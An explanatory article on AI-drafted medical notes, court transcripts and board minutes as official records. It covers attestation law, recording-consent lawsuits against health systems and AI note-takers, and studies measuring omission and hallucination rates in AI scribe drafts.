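# AI-Drafted Minutes, Medical Notes and Transcripts as Official Records

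## What makes a document an official record, and where AI drafting enters

An official record is the version of a document that an institution, and usually the law, treats as its account of what happened. Hospitals keep clinical notes of medical visits, courts keep transcripts of hearings, and companies and public bodies keep minutes of their meetings. Other doctors, appeal courts, regulators and insurers who were not present rely on these records, sometimes years later. Until recently, a person wrote these documents from memory, notes or a recording. Software now does much of that writing. It records the conversation, turns the speech into text and drafts the document, and a person then signs the draft, certifies it or puts it to a vote.

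### What turns a document into a record

An accurate document is official only if someone has a duty to make it, someone is entitled to make it, and someone adopts it by a signature, certificate or vote. Storage rules then keep the adopted version available and unaltered.

Section 753 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, the federal statute on court reporters, contains all of these elements. The section, last amended in 2011, requires federal trial courts to record their sessions verbatim, though the parties in civil cases can agree otherwise if the judge approves. Each reporter takes an oath. The reporter, or another person the court designates, attaches an official certificate to the original notes or recording and files them with the clerk, who keeps them for at least ten years. Only a transcript made from records certified in this way counts as official, so a spectator's transcript would not,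 even if it were equally exact.

Before 1982, an official reporter had to attend every session. Since then, the statute has allowed recording "by shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording, or any other method", subject to the judge's approval and to regulations from the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts. The law is stricter about who certifies the transcript than about how the session is recorded. The certificate makes the transcript prima facie evidence, which a court accepts as proof of a fact unless someone disproves it. In *United States v. Carter* (1965), a federal appeals court read the phrase to imply that the transcript "is subject to correction".

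Attestation is a named person's signed statement that a record is accurate or that they have reviewed it, and certification of this kind is its most formal type. Medicine uses a simpler type. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.24* (2015) requires every entry in a hospital patient's record to be legible, complete, dated and timed, and the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service must authenticate it, on paper or electronically. The eCFR, the government's online edition, had the same requirement in its *42 CFR 482.24* in July 2021. The current eCFR rule for agencies that provide care at home is more explicit. It requires the signature of a primary author who "has reviewed and approved the entry", and the agency must keep the record for five years after discharge, or longer if state law requires it. Neither rule depends on who typed the entry, so both leave room for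 AI drafts.

*Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), by the Australian Institute of Company Directors and Governance Institute of Australia, explains how minutes become an official record under Australian company law. A company must enter the proceedings and resolutions of a directors' meeting in its minute book within one month. The chair of that meeting, or of the next one, then signs the minutes within a reasonable time, and directors can review and amend them before they are signed. Signed minutes are prima facie evidence of what took place, and the two institutes think they should also be the "sole, permanent record" of the meeting. A director's own notes are not minutes. Neither is a recording or a transcript, however complete, because it does not meet the Corporations Act's requirement for a minute book signed by the chair.

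| | Clinical note | Court transcript | Board minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To support the diagnosis, justify the care and describe the patient's progress | To fix the testimony and the course of the proceedings | To record decisions and how the board reached them |
| Who adopts it | The clinician responsible for the service, by signature or electronic authentication | The reporter or another designated individual, by certificate | The board, by approval, and the chair, by signature |
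| Verbatim or summary | Summary | Verbatim | Summary |

In a court transcript, any departure from the spoken words is an error, but minutes are supposed to leave out most of what people said. The two Australian institutes advise against attributing remarks to individual directors and against recording the untested ideas that directors float in debate, so a flawless word-for-word transcript would still make bad minutes. Leaving out too much is also a risk, because courts give minutes more weight than directors' recollections, and a judge may doubt that the board considered an issue the minutes don't mention. A clinical note is also a summary, but the next clinician may act on a single detail in it, such as a dose or an allergy. Drafting a summary includes judging what matters, so software that drafts these records has taken over some of that judgment.

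### From the recording to the signed document

In medicine the software is called an AI scribe, or ambient scribe. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of its introduction at the Cleveland Clinic, defines it as a tool that records the conversation with consent and converts the recording into a drafted note for the clinician "to review, edit, and sign". Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, observed visits that used these tools during a pilot in the English Midlands. Clinicians greeted the patient, asked for consent and started the recording. During the visit they mostly stopped typing, and kept the computer or phone close enough to pick up both voices. Afterwards they stopped the recording, then checked and corrected the output. One of the two systems placed the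 text in the patient's electronic record, while users of the other, which ran on a phone, had to copy and paste it.

Several programs work in sequence to turn the conversation into a draft. One detects speech in the sound from the microphone and separates the speakers, so that the patient's words are not attributed to the doctor. Speech recognition then turns the sound into a raw transcript. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, converts that transcript into a note. Content is lost at this stage because the model selects what looks medically relevant, sorts it under the headings of a clinical note and rewrites it in clinical language. The result is the first draft, which no person has yet edited.

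UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe* sets out a workflow in which the clinician reads the entire AI draft, removes anything invented and signs an attestation to having "reviewed and verified that this documentation accurately reflects the encounter". The system then locks the note and keeps an audit log of who opened, edited and signed it, and when. The same guidance mentions that the physical examination section often comes from a template. A draft can therefore describe an examination in detail when the doctor did only part of it, or none.

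According to the Australian institutes, a board can get a draft from a meeting platform such as Zoom or Microsoft Teams, which records and transcribes the discussion, or from a generative AI tool, which writes draft minutes from some mix of the secretary's notes, a transcript and the papers circulated beforehand. Minutes drafted by a generative tool may include material that nobody said at the meeting. The institutes warn that the model may rely on the board papers, including management's recommendation, and leave out the questions directors asked to challenge that recommendation. The draft can also give too much space to a speaker who dominated the discussion or sat near the microphone. A court transcript should need only recording and transcription, because a verbatim record should not be condensed.

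An invented exchange shows how transcription errors differ from summarizing errors. A doctor asks whether the patient has stopped taking a blood thinner. The patient answers, "I didn't stop it. I just skip it when my gums bleed." If the speech recognition produces "I did stop it", that is a transcription error, and the model may then faithfully summarize a sentence the patient never spoke. Suppose instead that the transcript is accurate, but the note reads "Patient continues anticoagulant as prescribed." This is a summarizing error, because the note keeps the patient's first sentence and leaves out the second.

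Comparing the note with the transcript can reveal the summarizing error but not the transcription error, which only the recording or the memory of someone who was present can expose. The example is plausible, since *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) mentions the confusion of "did" with "did not" among the inaccuracies that clinicians have reported.

A summary can omit something that mattered, as with the skipped pills, or include a hallucination, which is content with no basis in what anyone said. It can also distort something that was said. In an example from UTHealth Houston, a patient remarks that the family has been "exhausted with the kids" and the note reports fatigue and increased stress at home. UTHealth calls this a hallucination, which seems slightly off, because the patient did say something of the kind and the software turned small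 talk into a symptom. A reviewer is likely to find this harder to spot than pure invention, since the note will sound familiar.

These tools leave behind more documents than the old methods did. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, points out that a single meeting may now yield a recording, a machine transcript, an AI summary and the approved minutes. These versions can differ in wording and in who is recorded as saying what. Adopting one as the official record does not delete the others, and an opponent in a lawsuit can request any that still exist during discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. According to the Australian institutes, that includes transcripts and AI drafts used only to help prepare the minutes.

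### When the drafter is not a person

A human scribe or company secretary is in the room and can interrupt. A medical scribe can also see the doctor press on the patient's abdomen. If a patient says something unclear, an AI scribe resolves the ambiguity without asking, whereas a person would be more "comfortable raising a question", as the lawyer Jennifer Geetter told Healthcare Dive. The software also works from sound alone, and clinicians in the pilot that Cresswell and colleagues studied had to change how they spoke so that the scribe would capture their reasoning. Partly for such reasons, the Australian institutes think it prudent for a company secretary to keep taking notes even when software is transcribing the meeting.

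This loss also matters if the record reaches a courtroom. Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the hearing that a party offers as proof of what it says. A note that reads "patient denies chest pain" is hearsay if a hospital offers it to show that the patient had none. Courts are wary of hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement, though they admit many routine records under exceptions that require the information to have come from someone with knowledge. A lawyer who doubts the minutes can call the secretary and ask what a sentence meant, but has no way to question a language model about what it wrote. Running the model again would not help much, since Healthcare Dive reports that the same tool produces a different note each time it is given the same visit.

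AI drafting should be compared with the work of real human drafters, not ideal ones. Clinical records were often incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent before this software existed, as Cresswell and colleagues note, and a doctor who types while watching the patient is not a neutral observer. Human involvement in drafting also declined gradually. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) reports that the first versions of these tools typically sent the recording, transcript and note to an outside company for human review, a step that newer versions skip. Those reviewers had not been in the room. For as long as the institution keeps it, a recording also allows the exact words to be checked, which a scribe's memory could not.

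The position of the person who signs a record has certainly changed. The signer used to be the author or could ask the author. Now the signer may be the only person who has read the document. Most of the law and guidance on AI-drafted records addresses one of three questions. The first is who vouches for the record, and what a signature is worth if the signer only glanced at the text. The second is how far a court should trust a text whose drafter cannot testify. The third is whether the signer, the institution or the company that sold the software should bear the loss when an error harms someone.

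### How many institutions use it

Estimates of adoption vary widely, largely because different organizations count different things. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted from January 15 to February 2, 2026, found that 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. In a separate answer, 30% reported using it for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, up from 20%. Neither category corresponds exactly to AI scribes. Larger figures usually measure something broader. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports a November 2026 Doximity survey in which more than half of physicians used AI daily, but that figure includes searching the medical literature.

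*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by Emory University researchers, examined the 2,784 American hospitals that used record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, in June 2025. It classed 1,744 of them, or 62.6%, as adopters of AI scribes. Under its broad definition, a hospital counted if its parent health system had installed an AI scribe or was installing one, even if few of the hospital's own doctors had used it. The 1,744 hospitals are only about 27% of all hospitals in the country, and the study did not count adopters among hospitals using other vendors' software.

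British figures are further apart still. In August 2025, 14% of 1,003 general practitioners recruited through Doctors.net.uk were using AI scribes, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*. Derksen and colleagues reported in May 2026 that 40% of 598 general practitioners were current users. Real growth may explain some of the gap. The respondents in the later survey were also younger and more often male than general practitioners in England as a whole, and men were more likely to use the tools, but weighting the answers raised the estimate to 43%. Doctors interested in AI scribes may also have been more likely to answer a survey about them. Current users switched the scribe on in only 60% of their consultations on average.

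Reported AI use in board work varies widely depending on who is surveyed. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April 2026, surveyed mainly corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff. Among respondents from public companies, 47% said their company did not expressly support AI in board work, and 71% were unsure whether their directors had used it for meeting-related tasks in the previous six months. OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards, polled 531 people in a survey that closed on June 1, 2026, and reported that 92% of directors had used AI for board work. Of the directors who used AI, 53% used it to write or clean up minutes.

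Both results can be true, because a director who pastes notes into ChatGPT at home may not tell the corporate secretary. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* describes a similar lack of awareness among directors. It reports that 49% had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work, while 96% knew of no instance of board materials being put into a tool outside the approved environment. Deloitte published no figure for drafting minutes, so the 53% is the more direct measure of AI-drafted minutes. However, that figure comes from a vendor with a product to sell, and it covers everything from a full first draft to a tidied paragraph.

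## Getting permission to record a conversation

An AI scribe has to record a visit before it can draft a note, and the first wave of lawsuits over these tools concerns the recording. Since November 2025, patients have sued several American health systems, alleging that nobody asked permission to record them. They claim that the recording itself injured them, whether or not the note was accurate.

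Money explains much of this. A patient who sues over a wrong note has to show that the error did harm, and the errors differ from one patient to the next, whereas some privacy statutes set the award in advance. The law firm Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed against the California health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare, relies on two such statutes. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) allows $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more. The state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) allows $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information, even if the patient lost nothing by it. Because a hospital's recording policy affects its patients in much the same way, a few of them can sue on behalf of the rest in a class action. Vendors also publicize who their customers are, which gives plaintiffs'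 lawyers "an easy roadmap", according to *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*, advice to businesses from the law firm Fisher Phillips.

HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, does little to help these plaintiffs. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* explains that a scribe vendor counts as the hospital's "business associate". Once the two sign the contract HIPAA requires, the hospital can send the vendor audio for scribing without the patient's consent, so it can comply with HIPAA and still break a recording law.

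### One-party and all-party consent

American recording laws differ on how many people have to agree. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is generally enough, so a doctor who switches on an AI scribe has already given it. Most states have a similar rule. In all-party states, which require everyone's consent, the patient and any relative who joins the conversation must also agree.

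Roughly a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, are usually classed as all-party, and the rest as one-party. The count varies from list to list because a few states fit neither group well. Oregon requires anyone recording a face-to-face conversation to tell everyone in it, but has no such rule for phone calls. Nevada is stricter about phone calls than about conversations in person. California's law covers both if the circumstances suggest that someone in the conversation wants to keep it private, as they clearly do in an examination room.

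### Whether the vendor is listening in

A California clinic can violate section 632 of CIPA by recording a patient without consent, even if its software does no more than a tape recorder. The vendor's role matters more under section 631, which prohibits outsiders from listening in on other people's communications. Vendors argue that their software is only a tool used by the customer. Plaintiffs reply that, unlike a tape recorder, the software sends the conversation to the company that made it.

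Courts in California have used two tests to decide whether a vendor that handles a conversation's audio is a third party. Under the "extension" test, a vendor that handles the audio only for its client counts as part of that client. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is a third party if it could use the audio for its own purposes, even if it never does. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in August 2025 in a case against ConverseNow, whose software takes orders for restaurants. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiff alleged that ConverseNow could use callers' words to improve its products and develop new ones.

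A court applied the same test to Invoca, which analyzes business calls, and let an eavesdropping claim proceed, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In state court, however, Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling* (2026) in July upheld Invoca's objection to a class action but allowed the plaintiff to amend the complaint.

The defendants did better in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which a federal court in Illinois dismissed in January 2026. The plaintiff alleged that AI had monitored her conversations without her knowledge. The court found that RingCentral, which ran the call platform, fell under an exception for communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. JD Supra's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* adds that Heartland was not liable merely for buying the service. The ruling may be of limited help to hospitals, because the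 claim was purely federal and a scribe vendor does not carry anyone's phone calls.

The most relevant ruling so far concerns Otter, a meeting assistant that joins online calls, records them and writes notes. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed claims under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and Illinois's biometric privacy law to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She rejected Otter's argument that it merely served the meeting's host because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that it kept the conversations and used them for its own business, including to develop machine-learning models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and, as Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai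 Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports, found that several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so what Otter did with the recordings has not yet been proved.

Otter's account holder had consented, which would normally be enough under federal law. However, one person's consent does not count if the purpose of the interception is a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, the plaintiffs argue that taking people's conversations to train software is a tort. If that argument succeeds, hospitals in one-party states could not rely on the doctor's consent alone when a vendor trains its models on the audio.

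Much then depends on what the vendor does with a recording after producing the note. The sued hospitals use a scribe made by Abridge, a Pittsburgh company. In *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, Sisson found it unclear whether Abridge trains future models on conversations from its clients. In 2020 the company said its training data consisted of 10,000 hours of conversations from patients who had consented.

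A visible recorder may also be easier to defend than a hidden one. Otter sends a bot that appears among the participants. Granola, the target of a proposed class action filed in the same court in July 2026, captures sound directly from a user's computer, so the others on the call may see no sign of it. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* argues that this makes Granola's facts worse than Otter's on whether participants had notice.

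### The Sharp HealthCare case

Jose Saucedo had a routine physical at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025, about three months after Sharp HealthCare began using Abridge. According to the complaint, a microphone on the clinician's device recorded the whole visit and sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where company staff could review it. Saucedo alleges that nobody mentioned the recording or asked for his consent.

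He learned of it from his note in the patient portal, which stated that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented". He says this is false. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports the allegation that Abridge inserted such statements automatically. According to the complaint, quoted in Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, Sharp used "boilerplate language" although it knew it had no reliable procedure for asking patients.

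According to the lawsuit, Sharp staff apologized and confirmed the recording when Saucedo contacted them. He wanted the audio and any transcript deleted. Staff told him that the vendor kept the data for about 30 days and could not delete it promptly, and they offered to remove or change the note instead.

Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court on November 26, 2025, naming Sharp and its affiliated medical groups. He alleges violations of CIPA and the CMIA, and seeks damages, an order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent, and corrections to the medical records. He estimates in the complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each, that would come to over $500 million, but only if a court found a violation for every patient. Sharp declined to comment. The case was still open in April 2026, according to eMarketer's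 *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

The consent entry makes this a dispute about the accuracy of the record as well as about privacy. If Saucedo is right, his official record describes an exchange that never took place, even though a clinician was supposed to review the note before signing it. A hospital accused of recording without permission would ordinarily produce the note as evidence, but a sentence that the software adds to every note doesn't show that anyone asked a particular patient. Notes by doctors who did ask also become weaker evidence, because they contain the same words.

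This error would differ from a language model's invention, which may appear in one note and not the next. Standard text is wrong in every chart where nobody asked the patient for permission, and it looks equally convincing each time. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* lists an amended record among Saucedo's demands; damages alone would not correct the error. Sharp's alleged offer to remove the note would have been a poor substitute because it could also have removed the account of his physical.

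### The suits that followed

Christina Washington, Dennis Gueretta and Rebecca Matulic sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in Northern California on April 8, 2026. They bring claims for invasion of privacy and under CIPA, the CMIA, the federal Wiretap Act and California's unfair competition law. They allege that the two health systems gave clinicians no standard script for obtaining consent and gave patients no reliable sign that a recording was in progress. They do not describe a false consent entry like Saucedo's in their own visits, but their proposed class includes any patients whom clinicians recorded after they had refused.

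The plaintiffs' CMIA claim would require more than spoken consent. They argue that sending audio to Abridge required a written authorization that named the recipient, purpose, information and duration, and told patients they could revoke it. On that reading, even a doctor who asked permission at every visit would have broken the law. The health systems could reply that the CMIA separately allows disclosure to companies that process medical data for a provider. Sutter told The HIPAA Journal that it carefully evaluates its technology and follows applicable law. In *AI Transcription Tools*, written soon after the filing, Paul Hastings expected the facts about consent and the transfer to the vendor to matter when the court considers whether to dismiss the case.

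Two more suits became public in November 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported on November 5 that a class action accuses Allegheny Health Network and its parent, Highmark Health, of violating Pennsylvania's wiretapping law by using Abridge. Pennsylvania requires the consent of all parties to a recording, so the central question should be much the same as in California, namely whether the patient agreed.

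The Dayton Children's Hospital case is harder to predict because Ohio is a one-party state, where the clinician's consent would normally make the recording lawful. That may be why the federal suit also focuses on what happened to the audio afterwards. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports allegations that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent for this. The lead plaintiff, whose two children received care there, including mental health care, also claims that nobody disclosed the scribe. The suit asks for damages and an order barring the hospital from using the software.

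Dayton Children's says it strongly disputes the allegations. Van Alstin describes the case as already having class-action status. That would be surprising so early, since judges usually decide whether to grant that status only after the two sides have exchanged evidence. As of late November 2026, the litigation was pending.

### A recorder nobody had approved

A hospital's consent procedure can't protect patients if the hospital doesn't know that software is recording. In September 2024, the AI transcription tool Otter recorded an online meeting at an Ontario hospital where liver specialists were discussing seven patients. According to the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner, the Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital the year before but was still on the calendar invitation. The physician did not attend, but Otter had access to the physician's calendar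 and joined anyway. It then emailed its notes to the 65 people on the invitation list, some of whom had also left the hospital.

Even a rule requiring only one participant's consent would have offered little defence, because the only person who had agreed to use Otter was not in the meeting. The breach began with an outdated invitation list, and nobody removed the bot when it joined. The notes reached former staff before the hospital could decide whether to allow them.

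### Ways of asking, and what each leaves behind

Hospitals' practices range from asking every time to assuming agreement. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it obtains written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. At the Mayo Clinic, patients must opt out if they don't want their conversations with nurses recorded, and 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that some probably don't know about the recordings. Spoken consent alone is common, according to a KFF Health News guide that POZ republished. Abridge's suggested script has the doctor explain that a tool will record the conversation to help write the note, and then ask, "Is that okay with you?"

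| Way of asking | What it leaves as proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or general notice | A copy of the notice | Does not show that this patient saw it or agreed |
| Intake form | A dated signature | The patient may not have read it, and it does not cover a companion |
| Spoken request before recording starts | The clinician's entry in the note | The software may have added the entry automatically |
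| Spoken request repeated once recording starts | The patient's answer in the audio | The proof disappears when the vendor deletes the audio |

Clinicians may not ask for consent even when their employer requires it. Kaiser Permanente says its clinicians must obtain consent before using Abridge, but Ligia Pacheco, a Kaiser social worker, told American Community Media that at her own appointment the doctor informed her that the app would be on rather than asking. She refused and the doctor stopped the recording, but she sensed enough discomfort afterwards that she later changed doctors. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) also quotes a Kaiser therapist and union representative, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, who objects to telling patients that the tool reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families. Patients may then feel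 guilty about saying no, and neither a signed form nor a recorded yes would reveal that pressure.

The audio is the best evidence of a spoken request, but it may soon be deleted. Kaiser says it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days, and Sharp allegedly told Saucedo that it keeps them for about 30. The California class in the Sutter case goes back a year, so most of the relevant recordings may have been deleted before anyone sued. Even while the audio exists, a patient may have no right to a copy. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a Washington court ruling to that effect.

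Once the vendor deletes the audio, the remaining record of the patient's consent is the chart entry, which is useful only if a person made it. Fisher Phillips advises businesses to turn off automatic consent text, require someone to confirm consent manually, and store that confirmation separately from the note. The audit log could then show who recorded the patient's answer and when.

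## How often AI drafts are wrong

The consent entry in Jose Saucedo's chart, if false, is one error in one note. Studies of many AI drafts have found errors in anywhere from about one note in twenty to almost every note. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error and what they compared the notes with. Almost all the studies tested first drafts, not signed notes.

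### Errors a reader can catch without the audio

Besides hallucinations and omissions, a draft can contain substitutions, in which the software writes a different drug, number or date from the one someone said. It can also contain wrong-speaker errors, in which the note attaches real information to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

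Whether a reader notices an error depends more on how plausible it looks than on its type. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A reader can see that this is wrong without a recording. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a note in which Cetraben, a skin cream, was replaced with cetirizine, an antihistamine. A doctor might well prescribe either one for itchy skin, so only the audio or someone's memory of the visit would expose the mistake.

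Other errors conflict with what the reader already knows. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up examination findings from telephone consultations. A doctor who remembers that the visit was by phone can delete those findings at once, but a specialist who reads the chart a year later may take them as fact.

Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. The clinician has to remember what is missing, and a later reader has no way to know. Plausible hallucinations are nearly as hard to catch. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) mentions a note that reads "no chest pain" although nobody had raised the subject. Doctors often write such phrases, and the signer may not recall whether the question came up.

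One other error doesn't fit these types well. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues used, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace instead. Notes from two products recorded that the splint had been applied. Because the clinician had mentioned the splint, searching the transcript for the word would seem to confirm the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists keeping a statement after the speaker has corrected it among the errors reviewers should expect. This error could also cause trouble in minutes, since directors often withdraw or reword a proposal before voting on it.

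### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

Supply Ontario, Ontario's purchasing agency, ran a competition to choose AI scribes that health-care providers could buy. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. The bidders ran them through their own software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 12, 2026) reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval.

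The evaluators found errors in notes from all 20 systems. Nine systems fabricated content, such as "no masses found" or a plan for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of them did so in both.

These figures count vendors, so they are not error rates. A vendor whose software made one mistake in two notes counts the same as one whose software made several, so 12 out of 20 does not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The test design may also have made the products look more accurate than they are. Vendors produced the notes offline with no evaluator watching, though they signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed the recordings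 several times and submitted the best result.

Accuracy had little effect on who won approval. It counted for 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy. A bidder needed 371 points in total but no minimum score on any single criterion, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems. It refused to give accuracy more weight, saying that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave accuracy enough. The auditor also recommended that the software require doctors to confirm they had reviewed each note.

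Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected to the report in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He argued that it covers how the 2024 procurement was run, not current use, that better systems have appeared since, and that clinicians are expected to review the notes in every serious deployment. His first point is correct, and because the errors arose in a test with simulated patients, none of them entered a real chart. But the same products did not necessarily make fewer errors in clinics, where background noise and interruptions are more likely. As for newer systems, Falk himself said that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate, and a test from August 2026 gives some idea of how often.

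### A test of newer products

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they do not name, and collected 565 notes, most from August 2026 and the rest from June. The consultations included British primary-care visits with actors as patients, American outpatient visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. They checked the notes against the transcripts, which they treated as correct. An AI model searched each note for possible errors, and then two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, tried to refute each important suspected error. A third model settled disagreements.

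At least one error survived this process in 177 notes, or 31.3%. Two clinicians checked random samples of the surviving errors without knowing which items the AI panel had accepted. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample. The 31.3% may be somewhat inflated because the scribes had no patient records and sometimes made up a name or sex that a hospital's system would have supplied. Without those errors and the invented dates, it falls to 24.8%.

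Many of the remaining errors resemble the ones in Ontario. One note recorded half the actual dose of paracetamol. Another listed a heart tracing as done when the patient had not yet booked it. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Newer products therefore still make serious mistakes, but the two tests cannot show whether the error rate has fallen, because they used different recordings and counted errors differently.

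The error rate depends heavily on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues told the panel to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. For about a fifth of the notes, they also gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. With the same notes and the same list of possible errors, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The strict figure is probably too low, because the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected items they saw to be genuine errors. The lenient figure includes minor matters such as text under the wrong heading. A hospital that asks a vendor for its error rate would also need to ask for the counting rules.

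### What human reviewers found

Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University and MedStar Health tested five AI scribes on 14 simulated visits (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*). For each visit, two clinical experts had listed the details a good note should contain. On average, the notes omitted or misstated 26.3% of those details, and each visit produced 16.4 errors. The one free product omitted or misstated 46.1% of the details, while the four commercial products averaged about 21%.

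Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. An average of three errors per visit could have caused moderate to severe harm. In the most dangerous case, the doctor had decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and to start an antibiotic immediately. The free product recorded in its note that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would begin only if tests confirmed an infection.

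The researchers also compared the transcripts of the four commercial products with professional transcriptions. The products' transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of these reached it. The language model apparently dropped or corrected the rest. Most errors in the notes therefore seem to arise when the model summarizes. Many medication errors, however, appeared to start with mistranscribed drug names.

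Draper and colleagues compared notes from seven products with transcripts that a person had checked. Omissions were again the most common error, at 83.8% of the total, while hallucinations made up 7.8%. Four doctors rated how much each error could affect the patient, and put 18.8% of the hallucinations and 5.3% of the omissions in the two most serious categories. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the serious errors because there were so many of them. The median number of errors also varied by type of visit. It was zero for a headache consultation with a clear diagnosis and five for a rash that the doctor was unsure about.

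These studies all used recordings or scripts, but Taylor and colleagues studied real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they reported that the software had misattributed real remarks or included them by mistake. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such error was a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

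The physicians judged the drafts from memory, without a transcript. Someone who has forgotten a remark will not notice that it is missing, so the omission figure is probably too low. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts they were asked to assess. But they knew their patients and could tell which omissions mattered, whereas a reviewer working only from a transcript may misjudge this.

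Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. But omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors they counted, far below the shares in the studies by Anderson and Draper. This is at least partly because the AI panel had to reject anything debatable. A wrong dose can be checked against the transcript, but whether a missing detail belonged in the note is a matter of judgment.

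### Comparisons with notes that people wrote

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes. The largest recent comparison of products appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on April 17, 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), researchers from the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten measures of quality, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization, without knowing who or what had written them.

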